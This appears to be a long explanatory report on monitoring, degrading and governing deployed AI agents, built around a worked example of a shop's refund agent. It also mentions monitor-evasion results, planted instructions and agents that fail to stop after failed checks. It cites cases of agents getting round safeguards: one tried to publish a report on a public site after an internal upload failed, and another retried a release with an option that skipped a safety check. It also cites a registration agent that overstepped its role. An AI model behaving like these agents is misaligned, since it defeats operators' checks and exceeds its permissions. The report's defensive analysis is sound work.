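Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the shop's 1,000 daily runs are harmful, and a monitor catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- real alerts: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 a day
- false alerts: 999 × 0.02 = 19.98 a day

Staff would receive about 21 alerts a day, one of which would be real. Over 20 days, they would read about 420 alerts to find 19 harmful runs, and the monitor would miss one other. If it flagged harmless runs at the 29.3% rate found in AgentDojo, there would be almost 300 false alerts a day.

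Catching a larger share of the harmful runs would hardly change this ratio. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-flag rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. A second monitor that examined only the flagged runs could achieve this. If it had the same error rates as the first and their errors were independent, about 0.9 real alerts and 0.4 false ones would remain each day. The improvement would be smaller if both monitors misclassified the same runs, as two language models often do.

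### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Monitoring a population of runs has its own false-alarm problem. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if the shop runs it once, on an amount of data it chose in advance. If the shop tests each day's runs separately for a month, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

Retesting a growing dataset raises the risk of a false alarm more slowly than testing new data each time, because each test reuses the earlier data. But a false alarm is still certain if the testing never stops.

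In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) measured how often repeated testing raises false alarms when monitoring a language-model judge, a model that scores other models' output. Li compared the judge's scores with human ratings over a moving window and reran the test after every new observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice. When nothing had changed, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams of chat replies and 67% of streams of summaries. A sequential test, which allows for repeated checking, raised a false alarm in about 3%.

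### A sequential test for a rising failure rate

Suppose the refund agent normally fails on 2% of requests, and the shop wants to know if the rate has risen to 5%. After each run, it asks how much more probable that result would be at the higher rate:

- failure: 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5
- success: 0.95 / 0.98 = 0.969

Multiplying these numbers over all the runs gives the likelihood ratio, and the shop raises an alert when it reaches 20, or evidence of 20 to 1. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying. After *n* runs with *f* failures, the total is:

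*L* = *f* ln 2.5 + (*n* − *f*) ln 0.969 = 0.916*f* − 0.0311(*n* − *f*)

The alert comes when *L* reaches ln 20, or about 2.996. Each failure adds 0.916 to *L*, and about 29 successes cancel one failure.

The ratio behaves like a gambler's money. Start with £1, multiply it by 2.5 after each failure and by 0.969 after each success. If the true failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is:

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969 = 1

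The game is fair, so the gambler's expected holding stays at £1 however long the game lasts. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching £20 to 1 in 20. The shop can therefore check after every run for years and still have at most a 5% chance of a false alarm.

If the failure rate has risen to 5%, the average gain per run is:

0.05 × 0.916 − 0.95 × 0.0311 = 0.0163

The total then takes about 184 runs on average to reach 2.996 (2.996 / 0.0163). The true average is somewhat higher, because the last failure usually takes the total above the threshold, not exactly to it.

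This calculation assumes that the test starts when the rate rises. If the agent is healthy for 1,000 runs first, the total falls by about 0.012 a run to near −12, and the test then needs about 930 runs to detect the change. A standard method called CUSUM avoids this by resetting the total to zero whenever it becomes negative. The shop then has to accept occasional false alarms and can only choose how rare they are. With a threshold of 30,000 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, false alarms would be at least 30,000 runs apart on average, or about a month, and detection would take around 600 runs.

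Bhardwaj uses a sequential test to decide when to stop testing an updated agent, and reports that this cut the number of runs by 78%. When there are too few runs to decide, the framework can return "inconclusive" instead of a pass or a failure that the evidence doesn't support.

### What can happen before the alert

At 1,000 requests a day, 184 runs take about four and a half hours. The agent would make about nine errors in that time, five or six more than at its old rate. If all nine were wrongful £100 refunds, they would cost the shop about £900. With the stricter threshold and 600 runs, the agent would make about 30 errors, which could cost up to £3,000.

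These delays apply only if the shop learns the outcome of each run immediately. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, lists correct answers that are missing or arrive late among the main barriers to monitoring. If staff check only one refund in ten, collecting 184 checked runs takes nearly two days, and the agent makes about 92 errors in that time.

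A test of this kind is a poor defence against rare, severe events. Suppose the agent sends one customer's full records to another in 1 run in 10,000, and an update raises this to 1 in 1,000. Each leak adds ln 10, or 2.3, to the total, and an alert at 20 to 1 requires ln 20, or 3.0, so it would take at least two leaks. The shop would wait about 2,100 runs on average for the alert. If even one leak is unacceptable, the shop has to prevent it, for example by limiting each run to the current customer's data.

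### Changes that averages hide

A change can also be large for one kind of request but barely noticeable overall. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily requests concern incomplete orders, and the failure rate on those rises from 2% to 12%. The overall rate rises only to 2.5%, and a test tuned to that change would need about 5,000 runs, or five days, to detect it. A separate test for incomplete orders would need about 44 of them, less than a day's worth. The figure of 44 assumes the shop runs ten such tests and raises each threshold to 200 to 1 to keep the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.

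Li found the same effect in an experiment where quality fell on only one topic. A test that pooled all topics never detected a mild drop, even when the expensive judge scored 30% of the items, but a test that kept the topics separate detected drops at the same budgets.

Monitoring can miss a slow change if the baseline moves with it. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a simulation of five agents that learned changing facts from one another. When the monitor's limits were set from an early period, it kept raising alarms as the agents legitimately updated what they knew. Limits based on the latest 200 rounds avoided most of these alarms. The researchers then had one agent gradually start giving bad answers. With the moving limits, the monitor caught the change when it took 10 rounds but mostly missed it when it took 800, and the other agents'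 accuracy suffered lasting damage. The researchers prove that a slow enough attacker can always evade moving limits like these, up to a certain amount of damage, and conjecture that every monitor has the same trade-off.

If the refund agent's failure rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, it would go from 2% to 5% in 30 weeks but never be more than about 0.2 points above the previous month's average. The shop should therefore also compare the agent with a fixed baseline, and replace that baseline only after staff have reviewed the new behaviour.

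There is little direct evidence of how quickly real agents drift. *Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before drift becomes detectable, but only in simulated workflows. Sediqin and colleagues came closer to a real measurement when they repeated their tests of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found an unexplained jump in instability, although that result covers one model and 50 tasks.

### Monitors vary too

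Many monitors are themselves language models, and their verdicts also change between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers ten times each, with the model version fixed and the temperature at zero. The main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed about 5% of its verdicts overall, and about 40% on the items where its verdict changed at least once. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found more instability in two small, older judges at their default temperature, on 29 pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. A majority vote needed 11 repeats to match the judge's long-run verdict 95% of the time. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) also used a close comparison, between two models that each won about half the time.

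Some monitors instead read the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A small classifier called a probe checks them for a pattern, which takes little extra computation because the model already produces the activations. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes on three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, then changed the batch size and the number format.

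| Monitor | Unstable verdicts |
|---|---|
| Judges at temperature zero (Ayyagari) | 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge |
| Small judges on close pairs (Yagubyan) | 13.6% |
| Judge comparing two well-matched models (*Behind Aggregate Scores*) | 21.2% |
| Probe reading the prompt (Khatri) | 0.076% |
| Probe reading the 20th generated token (Khatri) | 2.8% |

The probes' verdicts rarely changed when the text stayed the same. By the 20th token, rounding differences had led some pairs of runs to produce different text, and the probe's verdict changed in 12.9% of those pairs, compared with about 0.15% of pairs whose text matched. With 32-bit arithmetic, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. Khatri tested only sentiment and spam detection, and expects safety probes to be more sensitive to rounding because their cases are harder to separate.

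Averages hide most of this instability. The accuracy of Khatri's probes at the 20th token moved by only 0.31 percentage points, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, the overall result moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points while more than a fifth of the individual outcomes changed. A shop can therefore rely more on a judge's weekly failure rate than on its verdict on a single refund. For individual cases, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) proposes the sensible rule that a failed mechanical check always overrides a judge's approval.

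Errors by the judge also slow the detection of drift. Suppose a judge labels the refund agent's runs and mislabels 5% of successes as failures and 5% of failures as successes. A true failure rate of 2% then appears as 6.8%, and a true rate of 5% appears as 9.5%. The measured rates are harder to tell apart than the true ones, so the average delay before detection rises from 184 runs to about 580.

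The judge can drift as well, and if it becomes harsher, the agent's scores fall just as they would if the agent had got worse. Li's solution is to have the current judge rescore an anchor at regular intervals. Anchors are old items that people have already scored. Since they never change, a shift in their scores must come from the judge. The refund shop could use 200 past cases that staff had decided as anchors, and have the judge rescore one after every five live requests.

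At that rate, Li's system detected a real change of judge model in all 60 streams of chat replies, after a median of about 500 items, and in 50 of 60 streams of summaries, after a median of about 555. With only 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 streams of chat replies. Using too few anchors can therefore be worse than using none, because staff may trust the wrong explanation.

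### Practical gaps

Choosing a test is often easier than deciding what to measure, how to set a baseline and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Rao and colleagues drew on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and a review of 87 papers. Participants said it was often unclear how to make these decisions, and they disagreed about how often to monitor and who should do it. The report describes what practitioners find difficult, so it gives no failure rates.

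The data can also be hard to get. An agent's logs may be spread over several systems, and the firm that runs the agent may know little about changes to a model it rents. The refund shop might have to match records from the model provider, the order database and the payment service to reconstruct a single run. Those records also contain customers' personal details, so the shop has to decide how much to keep and who may read it.

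Monitoring long agent runs can be expensive, so some firms avoid it. Li's full system cost about 64% as much as having the expensive judge score every item. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the real declines in quality.

One participant said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor found an anomaly. A monitor that detects a rise in wrongful refunds at two in the morning does little good if nobody has decided who can lower the agent's limit, or whether software should do so automatically.

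## What should happen when the agent cannot safely continue?

When an alert comes at two in the morning, the shop's staff are asleep, so software has to respond. Switching the agent off would stop wrongful refunds but leave honest customers waiting. The usual alternative is graceful degradation, in which the system reduces its functions in planned steps, each with its own limits. This table lists the steps from the smallest loss of function to the largest.

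| Response | Failure it suits | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Limited retry | A brief fault that will probably clear | The order lookup times out, and the harness tries it again |
| Another tool or model | A longer outage of one component | The harness reads a backup copy of the order database |
| Reduced permissions | Signs that the agent has become less reliable, or that someone is manipulating it | The refund limit drops from £100 to £20 |
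| A fixed procedure | No approved model is available, but some cases are simple | A short program refunds parcels that never left the depot |
| A person | The decision needs judgement, or repeated attempts have failed | Staff decide who damaged the kettle |
| A safe state | Nothing that still works can act safely | The shop accepts requests but pays nothing |

The system doesn't have to go through these in order. If the gate itself breaks, payments should stop at once, and if someone seems to be manipulating the agent, a retry only gives them another chance.

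### Retries and substitutes

Retries work well against brief, unrelated faults. If a lookup fails 10% of the time at random, all three tries will fail only 0.1% of the time. But during an outage, all three fail, and the shop sends three times as many calls to a database that is already failing. A retry budget limits the number of tries, and pauses between them give the fault time to clear.

Retrying an action that a check has refused is risky, because an imperfect check may eventually let a bad action through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to limit this risk in its coding agent, Claude Code. A language model acts as a classifier that allows or blocks each action. When it blocks one, it returns the reason, and the agent may look for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks the user. If no user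 is present, it ends the process.

Ending the run at the first block would be too strict. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the tool calls in a sample of ordinary work. If those errors were independent, a harmless run of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of being blocked at least once.

An agent that chooses its own substitute can turn a small fault into a serious one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. A classifier blocked the attempt. In another Anthropic example, a software release failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. The harness should therefore hold a list of approved substitutes. If a substitute is another model, it also needs its own test results.

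### Removing tools level by level

*SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically reduces an agent's permissions. It sorts tools into five classes: reading, writing, running code, using the network, and destructive actions such as deleting a database. Each reduction removes the riskiest remaining class, until the agent can only read.

Simple rules approve or block the clear cases, and a judge model examines the rest. If the judge finds an action unsafe, the system blocks it and lowers the agent by one level. If the judge is uncertain, it looks for signs that planted instructions caused the action. If it finds any, the system also restores an earlier saved state. The agent regains one level after a set number of safe steps, such as five.

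The researchers tested the system on 200 benchmark tasks with simulated tools, both without attacks and under five kinds of attack. These are the results for one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with its reasoning mode off:

| Setup | Unsafe behaviour, without → with | Tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 51.2% → 28.7% | 95.3% → 94.3% |
| An agent and a critic that reviews its actions | 45.0% → 26.3% | 86.5% → 77.9% |

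The improvement is large, but the agents still behaved unsafely in more than a quarter of the runs that reached a point where safety mattered. The figures also cover the whole system, including its input filters and checks, so they don't show how much removing tools contributed. They are even weaker evidence about restoring tools, because single-agent runs lasted at most five steps. With a five-step window, an agent that lost a class of tools couldn't have regained it before the run ended.

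The order in which permissions are removed may not suit every attack. An attacker who wants to steal files needs network access, which the agent keeps after the first step down. The refund agent can do the most damage by paying refunds, so the shop might first cut its limit to £20, then let it only propose refunds, and finally only look up orders.

### A telescope that loses its connection

*JW-ASTClaw* (Tong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fallback sequence for a solar telescope at a coastal station in China. In normal operation, a remote language model plans the observations with advice from three agents that monitor the clouds, the image quality and the Sun. If the connection fails, the agents send plain summaries of their data, and a smaller local model is meant to take over the planning. If that fails too, the telescope's original rule-based scheduler takes over, and after that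 people run the telescope by hand.

The old scheduler is a strong fallback because it had already run the telescope for two and a half years. But it can only distinguish clear skies from cloudy ones and can't respond to a solar flare. Separate checks run on every command whichever planner is in use, so a bad plan from a model shouldn't damage the instrument.

The researchers timed the fallbacks. The agents' summaries took under 100 milliseconds, the scheduler responded in under half a second, and switching took less than a minute. They tested the system's cloud, image-quality and sunspot analysis mostly on archived data. They haven't yet compared the local model with the remote one, because the station lacks the hardware. The local model therefore has the least evidence behind it, although it is the planner that should take over first. A shop could avoid this lack of evidence by sending a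 few ordinary requests through its fallback every week.

### Why restoring function needs more evidence

The telescope system leaves full mode after three failed calls in a row and returns after a single success. If half of all calls failed at random, the system would stay in full mode for 14 calls on average, leave, and return after about two more. It would therefore spend 88% of its time in full mode. If it needed five successes in a row to return, that share would fall to 18%.

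Letting the agent resume quickly does little harm at the telescope, because a lost connection doesn't suggest bad judgement and the command checks still apply. It is more dangerous when the agent has lost authority for making mistakes. Failures are rare in a healthy agent, so each one is strong evidence of a problem, while each success is only weak evidence against one. In the earlier sequential test for a rise from 2% to 5%, it took about 29 successes to offset one failure. If the shop cut the agent's limit after two failures, the agent would need about 59 successes to offset them. Five successes prove very little, since an agent that failed 20% of the time would still get five in a row about a third of the time.

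As with promotion, the successes must also be relevant. An agent that can only read will build up safe steps by reading, but those steps are no evidence that it can pay refunds correctly. The shop should therefore count only proposed refunds that staff have checked.

*Agent Capsules* (Ray, 2026) tests a system that saves money by merging the work of several agents into one model call, which can lower quality. If average quality is below a set minimum at two checks in a row, the system switches to a costlier mode with more separate calls, and it needs five good checks in a row to switch back. For a group of code-review agents that lost the use of their tools when merged, average quality over seven runs was 0.724 with this mechanism and 0.313 without it, both below the 0.75 minimum. The runs with the mechanism also used 10% fewer tokens.

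This is good evidence for changing modes automatically. But Ray compared the mechanism with no mechanism, so the result doesn't show that five good checks are better than two. The stakes were also lower than for refunds, because returning too early would produce a poor code review rather than pay a thief.

Slow restoration makes false alarms disruptive, so staff should be able to end one early. If they check the flagged refunds and all were correct, they can restore the limit that morning. If the alarm was real, the agent should wait until they have fixed the cause. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical systems, likewise recommends that work resume only after someone has resolved the problem and renewed the system's authority.

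### Undoing what the agent has done

Cutting an agent's authority limits future harm but doesn't repair what it has already done. If the system saved a checkpoint, a copy of its state at a known moment, it can roll back to that state. Lin and colleagues' checkpoints include the agent's memory as well as its files. Otherwise, a false note an attacker planted in memory would survive the rollback and mislead the agent again.

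A rollback can restore only what the system controls. The shop can remove a false note or restore a customer's old card details, but it can't unsend an email or take back a payment. It also has to avoid erasing other people's work. If it restored the whole order database to its 2:00 state, it would delete the orders customers placed at 2:05, so it should reverse only the agent's own changes, which requires a log of them.

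When a rollback is impossible, the system may be able to take a compensating action, which offsets the original one. If the agent wrongly cancelled an order, the shop can place it again. This doesn't always restore the original situation, because the item may have sold out or the customer may have bought it elsewhere. Some mistakes, such as sending one customer's address to another, have no compensating action. In a task with several steps, the agent should therefore leave any irreversible steps until last, after every check has passed.

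### A refund that times out

Some failures make it unclear whether an action happened. Suppose the agent refunds £40 on a £200 order. The payment service sends the money, but its reply is lost and the tool reports a timeout. The agent can't distinguish this from a request that never arrived. If it tries again, the gate allows the second refund because the total is still below the £100 limit, and the customer gets £80.

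The solution is to make the request idempotent, which means that repeating it has the same effect as making it once. "Mark this order as refunded" is naturally idempotent, but "pay £40" is not. The shop can make the payment idempotent by attaching a unique key, provided the payment service supports this:

1. The gate records the refund as pending, creates a key for it and counts the £40 towards the order's limit.
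2. It sends the payment request with the key.
3. After the timeout, it marks the refund as "unknown" instead of "failed", and keeps counting the £40.
4. It asks the payment service what happened to the request with that key. If the service has paid, the gate records the payment and tells the agent that the refund is complete.
5. If the service has no record of the key, the gate sends the same request again with the same key. If the original request then arrives late, the service recognises the key and doesn't pay twice.
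6. If the service doesn't answer, the refund waits, and staff eventually take over with the key in hand.

The gate has to create the key, because an agent may act differently on each attempt. If the agent changed the amount to £39.99 and made a new key, the service would treat the request as a new refund. The gate should block any new refund on the order until it has confirmed whether the earlier one went through. Keys may also expire. If the service kept them for only a day, a retry after that could pay the customer again.

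If 1% of the shop's 400 daily refunds timed out after the money had gone, automatic retries without keys would pay four customers twice. At an average of £30, that would cost £120 a day. The shop could ask the customers to return the extra money, but some wouldn't.

### When stopping is dangerous

An agent processing a refund can safely wait, since the harm from delay grows slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that no single response is safe for every machine. Stopping may suit a robot arm fixed to a bench, but a walking robot that stops may fall, and one holding a hot pan may burn someone. Depending on the task, the safer response may be to put the pan down, retreat slowly or keep supporting a person's weight until help arrives.

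The survey calls the target a minimum-risk condition, which depends on the machine and the task. Designers have to choose it before work starts and keep enough resources to reach it. For example, a robot needs enough battery power to put down its load as well as to finish the job. If it loses its network connection, it should give up abilities that depend on the network but keep its balance and brakes, which have to work locally. The survey also recommends limiting automatic recovery attempts, because each may add wear, delay or another collision. The survey brings together existing research and does not test these recommendations.

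Software can face the same problem. The agent in the earlier example has moved half of a database to a new server, and stopping may leave both copies incomplete. The safe response might be to finish the current batch, block new changes and return users to the old server. The agent therefore needs permission to complete that short procedure even after it has lost permission to start anything else. It also needs enough left in its time and token budget to finish it.

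### Agents that do not stop themselves

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when to stop. It uses 97 tasks from industrial quality control, in which early checks determine whether later analyses are valid. For example, an engineer shouldn't use a gauge's readings to compare machines if the gauge is too inconsistent. The benchmark pairs versions of the same task so that a check passes in one and fails in the other, so an agent can't score well by always continuing or always stopping.

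The 13 models correctly continued 92% of the time when a check passed, but correctly stopped or changed course only 19% of the time when it failed. In 272 decisions, the agent calculated and reported the failing result correctly, yet it chose the wrong next step in 201 of them.

The 19% comes from a strict test that counts an error whenever an agent runs a forbidden analysis, even if its final report leaves the result out. Quality-control experts reviewed a sample of the reports using a more lenient standard. They estimated that 47% of the reports relied on invalid evidence after a failed check, with an uncertainty range of 31% to 61%.

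Changing the instructions had mixed effects. When the researchers said that a justified stop would count as finishing the task, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct stops rose from 23% to 79%, but correct continuation fell from 82% to 67%. The other 12 models still stopped correctly less than half the time. In another test on 32 tasks, spelling out the rules raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's correct stops by 25 percentage points with almost no harm to its other decisions, but it reduced GPT-6 Astra's correct continuation by 42 points.

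The problem is more severe in some settings than in others. On 16 genetics tasks whose instructions set out the protocol, three OpenAI models made 62 of 72 stopping decisions correctly. Even so, an operator can't assume that an agent will act on a failed check. If the refund agent looks up a return and finds "parcel not received", the gate should read the same record and block the payment.

### Handing a decision to a person

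Agents may be more willing to ask for help than to stop, but they don't always ask clearly. In *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough*, Bai, Ding and Taylor (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 simulated healthcare jobs, such as registering patients in an emergency department. In each of 120 runs, problems with equipment, patients and staffing built up over three stages. The number of plans that involved human support rose from 10 in the first stage to 111 in the second and all 120 in the third.

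At the hardest stage, only 62 of the 120 plans included a concrete request to an identifiable person or team. In 102 plans, the agent marked its request as urgent, which would give staff little help in deciding what to do first. In 49, the agent went beyond its role, as when a registration agent gave first-aid instructions. The agents never carried out their plans, so the study doesn't show what would happen to patients.

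The harness can require a clear handover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* says a handover should include the current state, the hazard, the task, the system's limitations, the available actions and the time left. For the timed-out refund, the message to staff might read, "The status of the £40 payment on order A173 is unknown. The agent can't pay again. Please check the payment service by 5 p.m." The log should also record who accepted the case, because otherwise the agent and the staff may each be waiting for the other to act.

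### How many cases staff can handle

Suppose the refund agent passes 80 cases a day to staff, and each takes six minutes. That fills one person's eight-hour shift. Then the monitor raises an alert and the system cuts the agent's limit to £20, which doubles the cases to 160 a day. One person can still decide only 80, so the backlog grows by 80 a day. After five days, 400 cases are waiting, which would take one person five days to clear even if no more arrived.

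In practice, 80 a day is already too many for one person, because cases arrive unevenly and some take longer than others. If arrivals are random and handling times vary widely, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait before someone picks up a case:

wait = 6 minutes × *u* / (1 − *u*)

Here *u* is the share of the shift spent handling cases. At 64 cases a day, *u* is 0.8 and the average wait is 24 minutes. At 76 cases, the average wait is nearly two hours, and at 80 it keeps growing without limit.

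Any step that reduces the agent's authority therefore creates work for staff. If the agent lost all permission to pay, its 400 daily refunds would take staff 40 hours a day, or five full shifts. The shop has to decide in advance where those staff would come from. If it can't find them, it could use a fixed program for the simplest refunds, tell customers how long the rest will take, and deal first with the cases where waiting would do the most harm. Approving cases automatically when the queue gets too long would remove the protection just when the agent is least reliable.

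### Approval fatigue

Even when staff have enough time, they may not read each request carefully. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approved 97% of requests for permission to act. Most of those actions were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. But the same users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a whole plan than to one command in a long series.

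Anthropic also ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the company's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment with little at stake. The classifier did worse on a harder set of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

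Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a study Anthropic published in February 2026. Experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but they also interrupted it more often. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki with notes on the study, sessions with full automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among the most experienced, while the interruption rate rose from 5% to about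 9%. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reprints an extract in which Anthropic cautions that some of the increase in automatic approval may come from users changing the default settings to suit themselves.

These users seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble. The study shows that they interrupt more often, but it doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments. The approach also depends on someone watching, and nobody at the shop is watching at two in the morning.

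A refund case that takes six minutes is more like a plan than a single command, so the shop's staff may do much better than Anthropic's testers. The shop can check by putting a few refunds it knows are wrong in the queue and blocking their payout. If staff catch fewer of these late in the day, the shop could shorten shifts or send them fewer cases.

### Weighing delay against error

Counting only errors rewards too much caution. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends recording separately whether each run succeeded and whether it was safe. It also divides safe failures into justified stops and unnecessary ones. If the refund agent pays the right amount but skips the identity check, the run is an unsafe success. Sending an honest customer's simple request to staff is an unnecessary stop.

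The shop can estimate when a review is worth its cost. Suppose the agent's decision has probability *p* of being wrong, the error would cost *L*, and a reviewer catches a share *d* of such errors. If the review and the delay together cost *c*, the shop should send the case to staff when:

*d* × *p* × *L* > *c*

For an £80 refund, suppose the review costs £4 in staff time and the delay costs £2 in goodwill.

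| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Review is worthwhile if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| All | 7.5% |
| Half | 15% |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's test | 55% |

Most reviews waste money when the reviewer is tired or the queue is long. If the backlog raised the cost of delay from £2 to £10, even a perfect reviewer would be worth using only when the agent's chance of error was above 17.5%. Staff could therefore catch more errors if they received fewer cases and could examine each one properly.

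The formula needs a realistic estimate of *p*, and it suits only losses the shop can afford and put a price on. It shouldn't override a hard condition. If a mistake could expose a customer's address to a violent former partner, the agent should wait no matter how long the queue is.

In other cases, delay does more harm than an error would. In Bai and colleagues' study, one simulated patient arrived at registration with a bleeding hand while the computer system was failing. An agent that refused to continue without a complete record would have avoided a clerical mistake but delayed the patient's care. In one run, the agent asked clinical staff to examine the wound and reported the computer fault to technical support. In another, it took a patient's name verbally and stored it locally so someone could complete the record later.

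## What do published frameworks require, and would they have stopped real failures?

Governments and industry groups have started to publish frameworks for AI agents. They share many controls, such as narrow permissions, repeated tests, alerts and a way to stop the agent. Most are voluntary, and few set a limit on how often an agent can fail.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The government launched it in January 2026, and IMDA revised it in May after more than 60 companies commented. MDDI's launch statement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents the framework as guidance under which humans are ultimately accountable for what their agents do.

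In the US, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) aims to promote voluntary standards led by industry, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. It places no requirements on operators. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST invited comments on agent security and on a concept paper about agents' identity and permissions. Since then, Booth (2026) has published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on identity, and NIST (2026) has opened a draft catalogue of attacks on agents for comment until 18 December. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence regulators and buyers.

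The most practical US document so far is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the isolated environments used to test models. Its ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though they may also apply to firms that deploy such agents.

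The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is law, but its strictest duties cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so most of the duties in the table below wouldn't apply to it. The shop would still have to make sure EU customers know they are dealing with an AI system.

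The fourth framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), is an open specification that any firm may adopt.

| | IMDA | NIST, NSA and CISA | EU AI Act | Cloud Security Alliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
| Limits | Least privilege, enforced by software where possible | Least privilege and a strict list of permitted network connections | Measures to reduce the risks the provider has identified | Lists of permitted resources and actions, with rate and transaction limits |
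| Testing | Repeated runs on varied data | Attacks on the controls before use | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Security tests that become stricter at higher levels |
| Monitoring | Alerts, each with a planned response | Monitoring for unexpected activity, and checks on the monitors | A monitoring plan after sale, and reports of serious incidents | A baseline of normal behaviour and detection of anomalies |
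| Fallback | Refuse if approvers are unreachable; terminate after a catastrophic malfunction | Rapid termination; stronger containment before restarting | A stop function that leaves the system in a safe state | Automatic halt, manual kill switch, return to a lower level |
| Numerical tolerance | None; each firm decides | None in the technical controls | None; the provider must set its own | Over 95% or 99% accuracy, depending on the level |

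### Tests without a pass mark

All four frameworks allow for variation but are vague about how much is acceptable. IMDA calls agent behaviour "inherently stochastic" and recommends running the same test several times, with small changes to the input, to see whether the results stay consistent. It doesn't say how many runs are enough. Five runs would seem to follow the advice as well as 500, but five successes in a row support only the claim that the failure rate is below 45%.

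The EU Act goes further. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to test it against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The provider chooses the thresholds but must do so before testing, which makes it harder to declare whatever score an agent gets good enough. Article 15 requires such a system to perform consistently throughout its life. This appears to mean consistent accuracy and robustness rather than identical output, so an agent could take different steps on each run and still comply.

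The Cloud Security Alliance does give figures. Its framework is a form of earned autonomy with four levels named after jobs:

| Level | What the agent may do | Time at the previous level | Accuracy needed to enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read and report | None | None |
| Junior | Recommend actions, with a person approving each one | 2 weeks | None |
| Senior | Act within limits and notify people afterwards | 4 weeks | Over 95% |
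| Principal | Act on its own within one domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% |

Every promotion also requires security checks, evidence of business value, a record free of critical incidents, and sign-off from named people. The specification lists automatic refunds "within limits" as work for a Senior agent, so the shop's agent would first spend two weeks reading and four weeks proposing refunds for staff to approve.

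An accuracy of 95% is a loose standard for payments. If 5% of the agent's 400 daily refunds were wrong, the shop would make 20 wrongful payments a day, worth £600 at an average of £30 each. An accuracy of 99% would still allow four a day.

The framework measures experience in weeks, but some agents complete far more runs in a week than others. Over four weeks, staff at the shop would approve 11,200 refunds, which would cost £44,800 if each check took £4 of their time. The shop needs far less evidence than that. It could give the agent 54 refunds a day instead and collect about 1,500 checked cases for £6,000. An agent that handled one supplier dispute each working day would finish the four weeks with only 20 cases. If it were wrong 10% of the time, it would still have a 12% chance of getting all 20 right.

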